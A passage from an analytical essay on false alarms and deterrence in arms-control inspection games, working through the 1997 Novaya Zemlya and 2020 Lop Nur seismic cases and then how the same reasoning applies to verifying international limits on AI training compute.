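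At exactly 27 per cent, the state does equally well by cheating or complying. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) explains why it complies. The inspector could always promise to accuse slightly more often, which would make compliance strictly better for the state and leave the inspector almost no worse off. The only stable outcome is therefore that the state complies at 27 per cent too.

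| In 10,000 cases | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 130 | 0 |
| Alarms | 617 | 500 |
| Accusations | 165 | 133 |
| Correct accusations | 33 | 0 |
| PPV of an alarm | 20% | 0% |
| Inspector's total loss | about 5,200 | about 1,330 |

Commitment cuts the inspector's loss by about three-quarters and leaves the state no worse off. The remaining loss comes entirely from the 133 false accusations, which hurt both sides. Both therefore have an interest in avoiding false alarms, as the book chapter *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out.

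An auditor who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that the system was useless, since it had produced 500 false alarms and caught nobody. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) reports a related complaint from officials and political scientists, who object that analysts always assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. He replies that to show compliance is the state's best choice, analysts must work out what the state would get by cheating.

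### Choosing the threshold in advance

Instead of choosing at random which alarms to act on, the inspector can require stronger evidence and accuse the state whenever the evidence meets that standard. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector chooses and announces a false-alarm probability. The best choice is the lowest one that still deters cheating, because a higher one only adds false accusations.

For the thief who takes three standard deviations of material from a nuclear plant, the cut-off is again 3.7 standard deviations. About one honest account in 8,000 exceeds it, so accusations are very rare, though all of them are still false.

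Avenhaus and Okada (1992) found in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that this false-alarm probability depends only on the inspected state's payoffs, not the inspector's. For any given false-alarm probability, the best test is the one most likely to detect a violation, as in ordinary statistical practice. An inspector can therefore design the test without knowing anyone's payoffs, and needs the state's payoffs only to decide how many false alarms to accept. They add that various international safeguards systems already work on this principle.

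The state's payoffs are hard to estimate, however, and a mistake can lead to large losses. Weissenberger observed that the inspector's expected payoff is highest at the edge of the range in which deterrence works, and drops sharply beyond it. Suppose the inspector puts the state's gain from cheating at 10 when it is really 12. Deterring the state then requires accusations after 30 per cent of alarms, so at 27 per cent it cheats every time, and the inspector loses about 30 units per case instead of 0.13. Raising the share to 40 per cent deters any state whose gain is below 18, and the inspector loses only 0.20 per case. Accusing after every alarm would deter almost any state, but the inspector would lose 0.50, nearly as much as the 0.52 it loses with no commitment.

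Commitment also works only while the inspector can still act. Suppose an inspector may make one visit in two years, and a visit always exposes a violation in progress. If a violation goes undetected, the state gains 1 unit and the inspector loses 1. If it is detected, the state loses 1 and the inspector loses 0.5. Without commitment, von Stengel's formulas give a two-thirds chance that the state violates in the first year, and the inspector expects to lose 0.67. Now let the inspector commit to a device such as a roulette wheel, whose odds the state can check, that gives a one-third chance of a first-year visit. The state complies in the first year. But if the visit takes place that year, the state can violate safely in the second, so the inspector still loses 0.33 on average.

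### O'Neill's objection

O'Neill granted that an inspector would benefit from making such a threat credible, but doubted that a sensible government would carry it out, because it would sometimes have to accuse a state it believed innocent when it would gain by staying silent and preserving the treaty. In the example, the inspector knows after an alarm that the state has complied, so it loses 10 units by accusing and nothing by staying silent. A state that expects this silence will cheat. O'Neill argued that anyone who assumes commitment should name the political mechanism that forces the inspector to keep its word. He knew of none he could rely on, so he left commitment out of his model.

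The penalty may disappear as well. An accusation hurts a state largely because other governments believe it. If everyone knows that the state always complies, they will dismiss the accusation, L will shrink towards zero, and the deterrent will be lost. A committed inspector therefore needs a response that hurts the state whether or not anyone believes the charge, such as extra inspections or a halt to trade in nuclear equipment.

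A treaty could set an automatic procedure, so that the inspector has no decision to make after an alarm. But the procedure isn't fully automatic if someone must choose to start it. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is hard to block, but a government must first ask for one, and none did for 25 years. Automatic rules also prevent inspectors from using what they learn after an alarm. An inspector who learned that a quarry blast had caused a seismic alarm would still have to act on it. *Commitment versus Flexibility*, a study of law enforcement, describes the same choice for agencies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, which can commit to an investigation policy in advance or decide how hard to investigate once it sees how serious the offence is.

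Reputation may also give the inspector a reason to act. An inspector that keeps its promise to act on an alarm loses 10 units today, but as long as the state believes the promise, the inspector loses about 0.39 fewer units per case. Recovering the 10 units takes roughly 26 cases. That is just over two years for monthly accounts at a plant, but 26 years for a yearly judgement about a state, and few governments plan that far ahead. More accurate sensors lengthen the recovery because there is less cheating even without commitment. With a false-alarm probability of 0.1 per cent, it takes about 1,270 cases. The state must also be able to see that the inspector has acted on its alarms, which it cannot do if the alarms come from secret sensors.

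### Responses that are mild enough to carry out

An inspector can keep a promise to query more easily than a promise to accuse. Suppose the inspector promises to query the state after an alarm. The query lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 unit, finds evidence in 90 per cent of violations and never finds any against a complying state. The state complies, so no query finds evidence and the inspector never accuses it. If a query did find evidence, the state would certainly have cheated, and the inspector would want to accuse it with or without a promise.

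Only the cost of the query still requires a commitment. Reputation alone would take about 22 cases to make up for that cost, because inexpensive queries keep cheating low even without a commitment, so making one adds little. But a treaty can pay for inspectors in advance and make their follow-up visits routine, which is much easier than obliging a government to make false accusations.

The answer depends on how conclusive the query is. If it wrongly confirmed the suspicion in 5 per cent of complying cases, as in the earlier example, 1 complying case in 400 would end with evidence of cheating from both the alarm and the query. The inspector would then face O'Neill's problem again. Drilling into the cavity of a suspected nuclear test is closer to being conclusive than a second look at the same accounts.

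In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) assume a mild response of this kind. After a false alarm at a nuclear plant, the two sides clear up the matter at some loss to each, and inspections continue. They studied a year with two surprise visits and a full check at the end, in which the operator gains more the longer a diversion goes undetected. If each visit misses a diversion half the time and there are no false alarms, the operator complies when the penalty is at least 50 per cent of the gain from a full undetected year. If an honest operator's loss from false alarms equals 10 per cent of that gain per visit, the penalty has to be at least 62.5 per cent, because false alarms make honesty less attractive. They concluded that planners could ignore false alarms, which is reasonable only if the operator loses much less from clearing them up than in this example.

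### Price wars between firms that have not cheated

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described a cartel that punishes its members although none of them has cheated. The firms agree to restrict their output, which keeps the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others sell, and the price falls both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree that whenever the price drops below a certain level, they will all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed period. This threat keeps every firm to its quota, so the firms know that every low price is the result of weak demand. They go back to competition anyway, because each would start to cheat if low prices had no consequences.

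Once the others are competing, a firm that kept restricting its output would only lose sales. Joining the price war is therefore in its own interest, so no firm has to make a binding promise. O'Neill's inspector, by contrast, is worse off for making an accusation.

Treaty partners could use the same scheme by suspending the treaty after an alarm. Suppose two states each gain 5 units a year from mutual limits, and either could gain another 10 in a year by cheating. A shared monitoring system raises an alarm in 95 per cent of years in which one state cheats and 5 per cent of years in which neither does, but it does not show which one cheated. After an alarm, both drop the limits for a fixed number of years and gain nothing from the treaty during that time. If they value all years equally, a two-year suspension is too short to deter cheating, but a three-year suspension is long enough. Neither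 state then cheats, but false alarms still lead them to suspend the treaty for about 3 years in every 23. If the false-alarm probability were 1 per cent, they would suspend it for about 3 years in every 103.

During a suspension, both partners know that the alarm was false and that both would gain from resuming early. If they can easily agree to do so, neither will fear a suspension. This weakness matters more for governments than for illegal cartels, whose members may find it risky to talk. The scheme also requires each side to have something to withdraw. The IAEA has no weapons of its own to limit, so it cannot respond to a suspicious result by dropping a restriction on itself.

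### States that no threat can deter

The PPV is exactly zero only if the threat deters every state. Weissenberger allowed for an inspector that does not know which of three types of state it faces and gives each type a probability. A violator breaks the treaty however good the verification is, a complier keeps it even with no verification, and a deterrable state would like to cheat but complies if the inspector sets its detection system suitably.

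Suppose 1 per cent of states violate the treaty and the rest either would comply anyway or are deterred. With a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.05, the PPV is about 15 per cent, compared with zero if no state cheats.

A second alarm is also more informative when states differ in type. If a violator cheats every year and errors in different years are independent, alarms in two successive years raise the probability that the state is a violator to 77 per cent. An inspector that has committed to mild responses can therefore keep acting on alarms that are probably false, and accuse a state only if it keeps setting them off.

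### When is deterrence worth its false alarms?

Weissenberger compared no verification with verification at the deterrent setting, the least intrusive setting that still deters the deterrable states. He scored the inspector's outcomes on a scale where accepting a complying state is worth 1 and accepting a violator is worth 0. Accusing a complying state is worth u_CC, and accusing a violator is worth u_CV. At the deterrent setting, the inspector accepts a complying state with probability y₁, so the false-alarm probability is 1 − y₁.

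If there are no violators, everyone complies under verification, and the only loss comes from false accusations. Without verification, the deterrable states cheat. Verification is therefore better when the probability s that the state is deterrable satisfies:

s > (1 − u_CC)(1 − y₁)

If a false accusation is worth 0.5 and the inspector falsely accuses 10 per cent of complying states, s must exceed 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. The rule leaves out the value of accusing a violator because deterrence prevents the violation.

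Violators usually strengthen the case for verification, since the inspector benefits somewhat from accusing them. Suppose that accusing a violator is worth 0.3 and that the system detects 90 per cent of violations. If 10 per cent of states are violators, the share of states that must be deterrable to justify verification falls from 5 to 1.8 per cent.

The inspector can also take a middle course between the deterrent setting and no verification, giving up on deterrence but still accusing a state when the evidence is strong. Weissenberger calls this the Bayes solution. The inspector assumes that deterrable states will cheat, uses their share as a fixed prior and applies the action threshold to each piece of evidence. In Weissenberger's numerical example, a false accusation is worth 0.7 and a correct one 0.3, which makes the threshold 50 per cent. The square of the detection probability plus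 the square of the probability of accepting a complying state equals 1. The next table applies the example to 10,000 states, of which 5 per cent are deterrable and none are violators. In this example, deterrence requires a false-alarm probability of 20 per cent.

| | Deterrent setting | Bayesian setting | No verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that violate | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Violators accused | 0 | 26 | 0 |
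| Complying states accused | 2,000 | 13 | 0 |
| PPV | 0% | 67% | – |
| Value to the inspector | 0.9400 | 0.9504 | 0.9500 |

The Bayesian setting has by far the most reliable alarms, but it misses 95 per cent of violations and is barely better than no verification. The inspector prefers it here because deterrence would mean accusing 2,000 complying states to stop 500 others from cheating. If the deterrable share were 10 per cent, the deterrent setting would still be worth 0.940, while the Bayesian one would be worth 0.902. Weissenberger's inspector switches when the two settings are worth the same, which in this example happens at a deterrable share of about 6 per cent. Not verifying is strictly best only if the inspector gains nothing by accusing a violator.

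Under the deterrent setting, the inspector cannot learn the deterrable share from the system's results. Compliers and deterrable states both comply and set off false alarms at the same rate, so a long record without violations does not show whether the system restrained the state or the state would have complied anyway. The inspector has to rely on other evidence, such as how the state behaved before verification began or how much it would gain by cheating now.

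Weissenberger wrote in January 1991, as American views of the Soviet Union were changing. Some American specialists had come to prefer informal restraint to treaties with strict verification, while others wanted to replace punishment with dispute settlement. In his model, less verification is justified when the partner is very probably a complier. The risk is that the partner's attitude could change back, since a deterrable state cheats once nobody is checking.

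## What did the seismic alarms of 1997 and 2020 justify?

American trust in Moscow had grown by the mid-1990s, but it was still fragile. Russia signed the CTBT in September 1996, and eleven months later American officials suspected that it had set off a nuclear device on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. In February 2026, American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020 near Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang. Both cases began with a small tremor, and seismologists outside the American government published their own analyses of the signals.

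### The tremor in the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997 seismographs recorded a magnitude 3.5 tremor near Novaya Zemlya, where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) describes the American response. Two days after the tremor, a CIA-chaired committee of specialists told senior officials that Russia had probably conducted a test. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint, and on 27 August the US government released a statement about a seismic event "with explosive characteristics". Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, replied the next day that the tremor was an ordinary earthquake in the Kara Sea, 60 miles from the island, according to *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (Jamestown Foundation, 1997).

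The analysts had reasons to be suspicious. Mikhailov had recently visited the test site, and satellites had photographed crews lowering equipment into the ground, with cables running to nearby buildings. One analyst called the activity a "dead ringer" for past tests. The tremor also came close to the hour, as earlier tests had, and some of its signals resembled those from earlier tests.

The location was evidence against a test. Within about an hour of the tremor, computers at the test ban's prototype data centre in Virginia placed it more than 60 miles from the island. The committee discarded the signals from Russia and Sweden because it thought the sensors there were poorly calibrated. It concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert omitted this doubt and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old Russian test.

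A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the coordinates mattered. Suppose the activity at the site had raised the probability of a test that day to 20 per cent, and that signals resembling past tests had a likelihood ratio of 10. The probability of a test would then be 71 per cent. With the losses assumed earlier, an accusation is the best response above 63 per cent, so a strong complaint was reasonable given the alert as written. But a test at the site would almost never appear to come from 100 km out at sea. If a test were a thousand times less likely than an undersea earthquake to produce that apparent location, the probability would fall to 0.25 per cent, and the tremor would warrant no response.

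### What the seismologists found

Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, had several independent reasons for calling the event an earthquake. The first was its location, under about 400 metres of water. A nuclear test there would have needed a vast drilling operation, and hydroacoustic sensors might have detected it. By October the CIA had found no sign of underwater drilling, unusual radioactivity or an underwater blast.

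The signal also differed from that of a nuclear test. An explosion pushes outward and produces strong P waves, while an earthquake moves blocks of rock past each other and produces relatively strong S waves, which shake the ground from side to side. The nearest monitoring array, in northern Norway, was out of service, so Richards and Kim used records from a research station in Finland. The P waves were weak compared with the S waves, as in an earthquake. S waves travel more slowly than P waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. That gap was about eight seconds longer than for an earlier nuclear test at the site. An aftershock followed about four hours later.

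Ringdal (1997), of the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR, placed the event at least 100 km from the test site. The estimated error in his best location was only about 10 km, but he cautioned that the true error was uncertain. Norwegian scientists had told the Pentagon within five days that the tremor was offshore.

The American government was slow to accept this. In early September the committee reported that the tremor had occurred at sea and had nothing to do with the activity on the island. In October a National Security Council official still called it more likely than not an explosion. On 4 November the CIA (1997) published the conclusions of an outside panel, which found that the event was "almost certainly not associated" with the test site and was not nuclear. The panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or some other kind of explosion. Some officials had wondered whether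 the tremor came from the collapsing hull of a nuclear submarine that Russia had dumped in the Kara Sea.

Arms Control Today's *Testing the CTB Regime* criticised the panel for not calling the event an earthquake. An inspector did not need to know whether it was an earthquake or a collapsing hull, because neither breaks the treaty. But the delay did harm. Richards and Kim complained that some people were using the event to argue that nobody could verify the test ban, when it showed that seismologists could locate and identify even a small tremor near the Russian site.

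The panel agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments on the island that August. Moscow said they involved no nuclear fission, and the United States had done similar experiments in Nevada that summer. Such "subcritical" experiments squeeze plutonium with chemical explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the test ban permits them. They need tunnels, cables and instruments similar to those used in a forbidden test, so preparations at a test site are weaker evidence of a forbidden test than they seem.

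### The American charge over Lop Nur

In 2019 the State Department reported that China had probably carried out several nuclear weapon-related "tests or experiments" the year before, but it did not find a violation. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) describes a speech by Thomas DiNanno of the State Department on 6 February 2026 as the first direct American accusation that China had broken its test-ban obligations. DiNanno said China had used a method called decoupling to hide a test on 22 June 2020.

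On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". He ruled out an earthquake or a mining blast and thought the signal quite consistent with a nuclear test. That consistency bears on the detection probability but not on the false-alarm probability. Six days later in Geneva, he made the weaker claim that the event was a "probable explosion".

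China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless, and a spokesperson repeated this at a press conference (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026).

### How decoupling works

An explosive packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. If the explosive sits in the middle of a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the wall and pushes on it more gently, so the wave is weaker. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried detonating devices in cavities during the Cold War.

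A 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Liang cites, put the largest decoupling factor on record at 70, in a salt dome, and the factor for harder rock at 20 to 40. Liang notes that China's tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think the site is well suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake.

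Ben Dando, head of seismology at NORSAR, told NPR that the signal from the alleged test would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT if it came from an ordinary nuclear test. A decoupled test could have been hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a German foreign policy institute, multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons. It attributes the 10 tons to the State Department, although Yeaw declined to give a yield.

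SWP's paper argues that 200 to 400 tons is too much for a permitted experiment, which points to a nuclear explosion. This reasoning is circular because the estimate holds only if China decoupled the explosion, which is part of what the evidence is supposed to prove. Without decoupling, a small blast would produce the same signal. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst, says in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a few tons of chemical explosive could have caused it.

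Decoupling explains how a large test could leave a small signal, but it would explain almost any small tremor near a test site equally well. It also requires a large cavity. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, gives a radius of about 20 metres to hide one kiloton. If the volume needed is proportional to the yield, hiding 200 to 400 tons would take a radius of 12 to 15 metres, which would mean digging out about 7,000 to 13,000 cubic metres of rock. Kitov adds that radioactive material may still leak through cracks in hard rock.

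### One signal or two?

On 6 February 2026 the CTBTO, which runs the test ban's monitoring network, reported that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day in question. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) reported that it had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. The statements are compatible because the network can identify tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level, so the organisation could not assess their cause with confidence. For the same reason, the first statement was good evidence against a large test without decoupling but almost no evidence against a decoupled one.

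SWP's paper treats the second event as a reason for suspicion, because a cavity can collapse shortly after an explosion. Science's report also mentions that possibility, but adds that ordinary earthquakes can come in close pairs. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 km apart. If they are even roughly right, the second event was not the collapse of a cavity made by the first. The coordinates may be far off because the signals were so weak, but a collapse would still be a little surprising after a well-decoupled explosion, which is supposed to leave its cavity wall mostly intact.

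NORSAR found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the same time. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, which is the opposite of the 1997 pattern and fits an explosion. NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can produce this pattern too, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and that it could not locate the event precisely. It could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

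### How much is the signal worth?

The likelihood ratio depends on how often non-nuclear tremors in the area look like nuclear tests. Suppose that 80 per cent of these tremors are earthquakes and 20 per cent are chemical blasts. Suppose also that strong P waves appear in 90 per cent of nuclear tests, 90 per cent of chemical blasts and 15 per cent of earthquakes. Strong P waves would then appear in 30 per cent of non-nuclear tremors, giving a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3.

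The evidence would be stronger if, as Yeaw says, the signal looked like a single explosion, unlike a typical mining blast. If only one blast in ten looks like that, the ratio rises to 6.5. If records from more stations also showed that just 1.5 per cent of local earthquakes resemble explosions, it would reach 30. Even if seismologists could exclude every earthquake, the ratio in this example could not exceed 50, because a single chemical blast would still look like a small nuclear one. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that 3 to 30 is a fair range for the ratio given the public evidence.

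### How many innocent tremors are there?

The prior probability that a small tremor near Lop Nur is a nuclear test depends partly on how many innocent tremors occur there. Natural earthquakes do happen in the area. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) describes one of magnitude 4.8 close to the test site, with waves that looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of China's nuclear tests.

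Small tremors are much more common, and most never reach the official catalogues. Kitov used a computer to search the monitoring network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 for weak signals that resembled those of known events in the region. In an area of roughly 780 by 750 km, he found 30 events in three days, 12 of them on 22 June. The official catalogue had one. Kitov did not know the time of the alleged test, so he could not pick it out among the twelve, and no analyst had checked his results.

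He suspected that most of the 30 came from mining, because two-thirds fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. and only one fell between midnight and 6 a.m. He did not give the time zone. If he used UTC, as the official catalogue does, the six hours with only one of the 30 ran from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in Beijing, which makes mining a less convincing explanation.

Ten events a day is about 3,650 a year. If they were spread evenly, about 50 a year would fall within 50 km of the test site. The prior then depends on how many tests China conducts there.

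- One test every 20 years gives a prior of about 0.1 per cent.
- One test every two years gives about 1 per cent.
- Five or six tests a year give about 10 per cent.

Real tremors cluster, and most of those Kitov found were in places with a history of activity. If only 10 tremors a year occur near the site, the lowest prior is 0.5 per cent and the middle one is about 5 per cent.

With the same 50 innocent tremors a year and a likelihood ratio of 3, about 15 would look like explosions. Even with a ratio of 30, one or two would. An analyst who searched several years of records for the most explosion-like tremor near Lop Nur would therefore find a suspicious one whether or not China had tested.

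### Nine answers from one signal

The following illustrative grid combines the three likelihood ratios with the three priors and shows the best response in each case, using the losses from the earlier example. With those losses, doing nothing is best when the resulting probability is below 4.1 per cent, and an accusation is best when it is above 63 per cent.

| Likelihood ratio of the signal | Prior 0.1% | Prior 1% | Prior 10% |
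|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3%: nothing | 2.9%: nothing | 25%: query |
| 10 | 1.0%: nothing | 9%: query | 53%: query |
| 30 | 2.9%: nothing | 23%: query | 77%: accusation |

An accusation is the best response in only one cell, where the signal is very distinctive and the inspector already believed that China tested several times a year. If DiNanno's unqualified charge means at least 95 per cent certainty, the public evidence supports it only if the prior probability of a test was at least 39 per cent for a likelihood ratio of 30, or 66 per cent for a ratio of 10. With 50 innocent tremors a year near the site, a prior of 39 per cent implies about 32 nuclear tests a year.

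The best response in each cell depends on how much harm each error is assumed to do. If a missed violation did ten times as much harm as in the example, an accusation would be best in the four cells above 17 per cent. If a missed violation did only as much harm as a false accusation, an accusation would not be best in any cell. There is reason to think a false accusation could do a lot of harm. SWP's paper notes that the US moratorium on testing allows the country to resume if another state tests, and argues that China and Russia would learn more than the United States from a return to testing.

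### Other public evidence

Rodgers and Bermudez, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They called the result inconclusive, since China could have tested elsewhere on the large site or left no visible trace. If a test would show up in such a pair of images 30 per cent of the time, finding no sign of one lowers the probability of a test from 9 per cent to about 7.

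Images from later years do show new tunnels, drilling and buildings. China has only 45 past tests to learn from, compared with more than a thousand for the United States, and is quickly enlarging its arsenal. These are reasons to choose a higher prior, but the new tunnels could also serve permitted experiments, as the equipment at Novaya Zemlya did in 1997.

The SWP paper argues that if Beijing does not answer the charge openly, there will be strong grounds for concluding that the event was a secret test. That gives silence too much weight, because China is secretive about its nuclear weapons whether or not it tests them. If it would withhold data 95 per cent of the time after a test and 80 per cent otherwise, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and silence raises the probability of a test from 9 per cent to about 11.

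### What could secret intelligence change?

Yeaw would not tell NPR whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, published by the Polish research institute PISM, notes that the State Department's 2020 report referred readers with clearance to classified intelligence. According to Science, such evidence might include pictures of a containment vessel before its installation, intercepted conversations between weapons scientists, or radioactive traces collected by an American aircraft.

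Intelligence about the date would matter most if it came before anyone looked at the tremor. The earlier assumption was that about one innocent tremor a week occurs near the site, so the expected number on any given day is 0.14. If a source had reported a planned test on 22 June and had a 20 per cent chance of being right, a tremor near the site that day would have a 59 per cent chance of being a test, before any analysis of its waves. If that analysis gave a likelihood ratio of 10, the chance would rise to 94 per cent. A fairly unreliable report can therefore justify the American position, provided that the tremor did not influence how analysts interpreted the report.

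The 1997 case shows that this kind of evidence can mislead. Analysts had satellite pictures of preparations on the day of the tremor. The preparations were real, but they were for something other than a nuclear test. Distinguishing a forbidden test from a permitted experiment requires evidence of whether a nuclear chain reaction occurred, such as radioactive gases from fission.

Other governments cannot check any of this. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, reports that Yeaw acknowledged some countries might not fully trust American assessments. The grid fairly summarises their position if they rely on the public record. The signal may stay in dispute for decades, like the flash that an American satellite recorded near southern Africa in 1979.

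### Questions that China could still answer

A query is the best response over much of the grid, but the formal procedures for making one will not be available until the CTBT is in force. An informal query could still work six years after the event. Paul Richards, who had studied the 1997 tremor, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have more detailed records from their large earthquake network, most of which is closed to outsiders. Those records could show where the two events were and how deep. A depth of tens of kilometres, or two locations far apart, would nearly rule out a test. Two shallow events at one spot on the test site would make a test more likely, although a chemical blast would still be possible.

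Xenon from 2020 has decayed, but a cavity 12 metres or more in radius would probably still be there, or have left a zone of broken rock. Science's report describes instruments that can detect underground voids by measuring changes in gravity or electrical resistance at the surface. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China, Russia and the United States visit each other's test sites. The Biden administration invited observers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined. In the speech covered by Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw said China also rejected seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its own site.

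Meanwhile, the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect decoupled signals, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Such experiments help to show what a hidden test would look like, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often ordinary earthquakes and quarry blasts around Lop Nur produce similar signals. The best records of those events are probably in China.

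## How would the calculation run for an agreement limiting AI?

Seismologists could compare the signal from Lop Nur with records of known explosions and earthquakes. An agreement limiting artificial intelligence would start without comparable records, because no state has ever kept or broken such an agreement. Researchers have only begun to test the instruments that would raise the alarms.

### What might an agreement restrict?

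Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips together, often for months. Most proposals would limit this computation, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four set a ceiling on training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The strictest would also monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of measure.

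Some proposals would also ban research that makes AI more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that limits on chips alone would not stop progress, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

By October 2026 governments had not agreed on any international limit of these kinds, so inspectors had nothing to verify. The nearest equivalent is a national measure, the restrictions the United States has placed on exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these controls assume somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no way of doing so.

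### Undeclared data centres

A large data centre produces a lot of heat, and satellites can see the equipment that removes it. Koopmanschap and Barten report on a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm probability for the program, and nobody had tried to hide the sites it was tested on. They think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if it were actively concealed.

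Many lawful sites look similar. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts, and smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw steady power around the clock. At about 1 megawatt, a data centre has the same kind of cooling units as a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

Lawful data centres can also be missing from public lists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that such lists vary in completeness, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the identity of the company using a site is sometimes secret. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its public data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of China's AI computing power, and suggests that American export controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive. Absence from a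 public list is therefore almost no evidence of a violation in China, though absence from the state's own declaration would be much stronger evidence.

A satellite search also covers a huge number of buildings. Suppose an inspector scans a million buildings, ten of which contain a forbidden data centre, and the false-alarm probability is 0.1 per cent. Even if the search finds all ten, it also flags about 1,000 lawful buildings, so the PPV is about 1 per cent.

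Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with electricity records, which they regard as independent. The two may be independent for a hidden data centre, but a cryptocurrency mine has both the cooling equipment and the steady power demand, so it would set off both alarms.

### Chips missing from a count

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more promising than looking for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites. Inspectors would record each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. An alarm would be a difference between the number of chips recorded and the number counted, as with material accounting at a nuclear plant.

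An honest owner's count can fall short because a chip has failed, because the owner has sold or moved it without telling anyone, or because a clerk has copied a serial number wrongly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would require companies to report every resale or relocation, and inspectors to verify the disposal of defunct chips so that nobody can quietly resell them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) would also check customs data for chip imports that exceed what a country's declared sites need. A distributor that stocks up before a price rise would also cause such an excess.

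Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often an honest count would fall short, but a rough calculation suggests that the gaps could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. If 1 per cent fail each year and owners forget to report one failure in ten, the count would fall short by about 20,000 chips a year without any cheating, enough for two clusters of the smallest size that satellites can detect.

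The opening inventory would have gaps too. Public sources trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed deal between the United States and China and reports the proposal's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The other 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips.

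### Workloads that do not match the declaration

An agreement might let a data centre run existing models for customers, which engineers call inference, but forbid it to train new ones. Inspectors would then need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes one method. Inspectors rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, then use power meters to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place. A rerun of honestly declared work may not match exactly, because inference can give slightly different results each time.

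Another method is to recognise training from a chip's power use. Each training step has a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update, which adjusts the model. Inference has only the forward pass. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. The optimiser update was especially easy to recognise.

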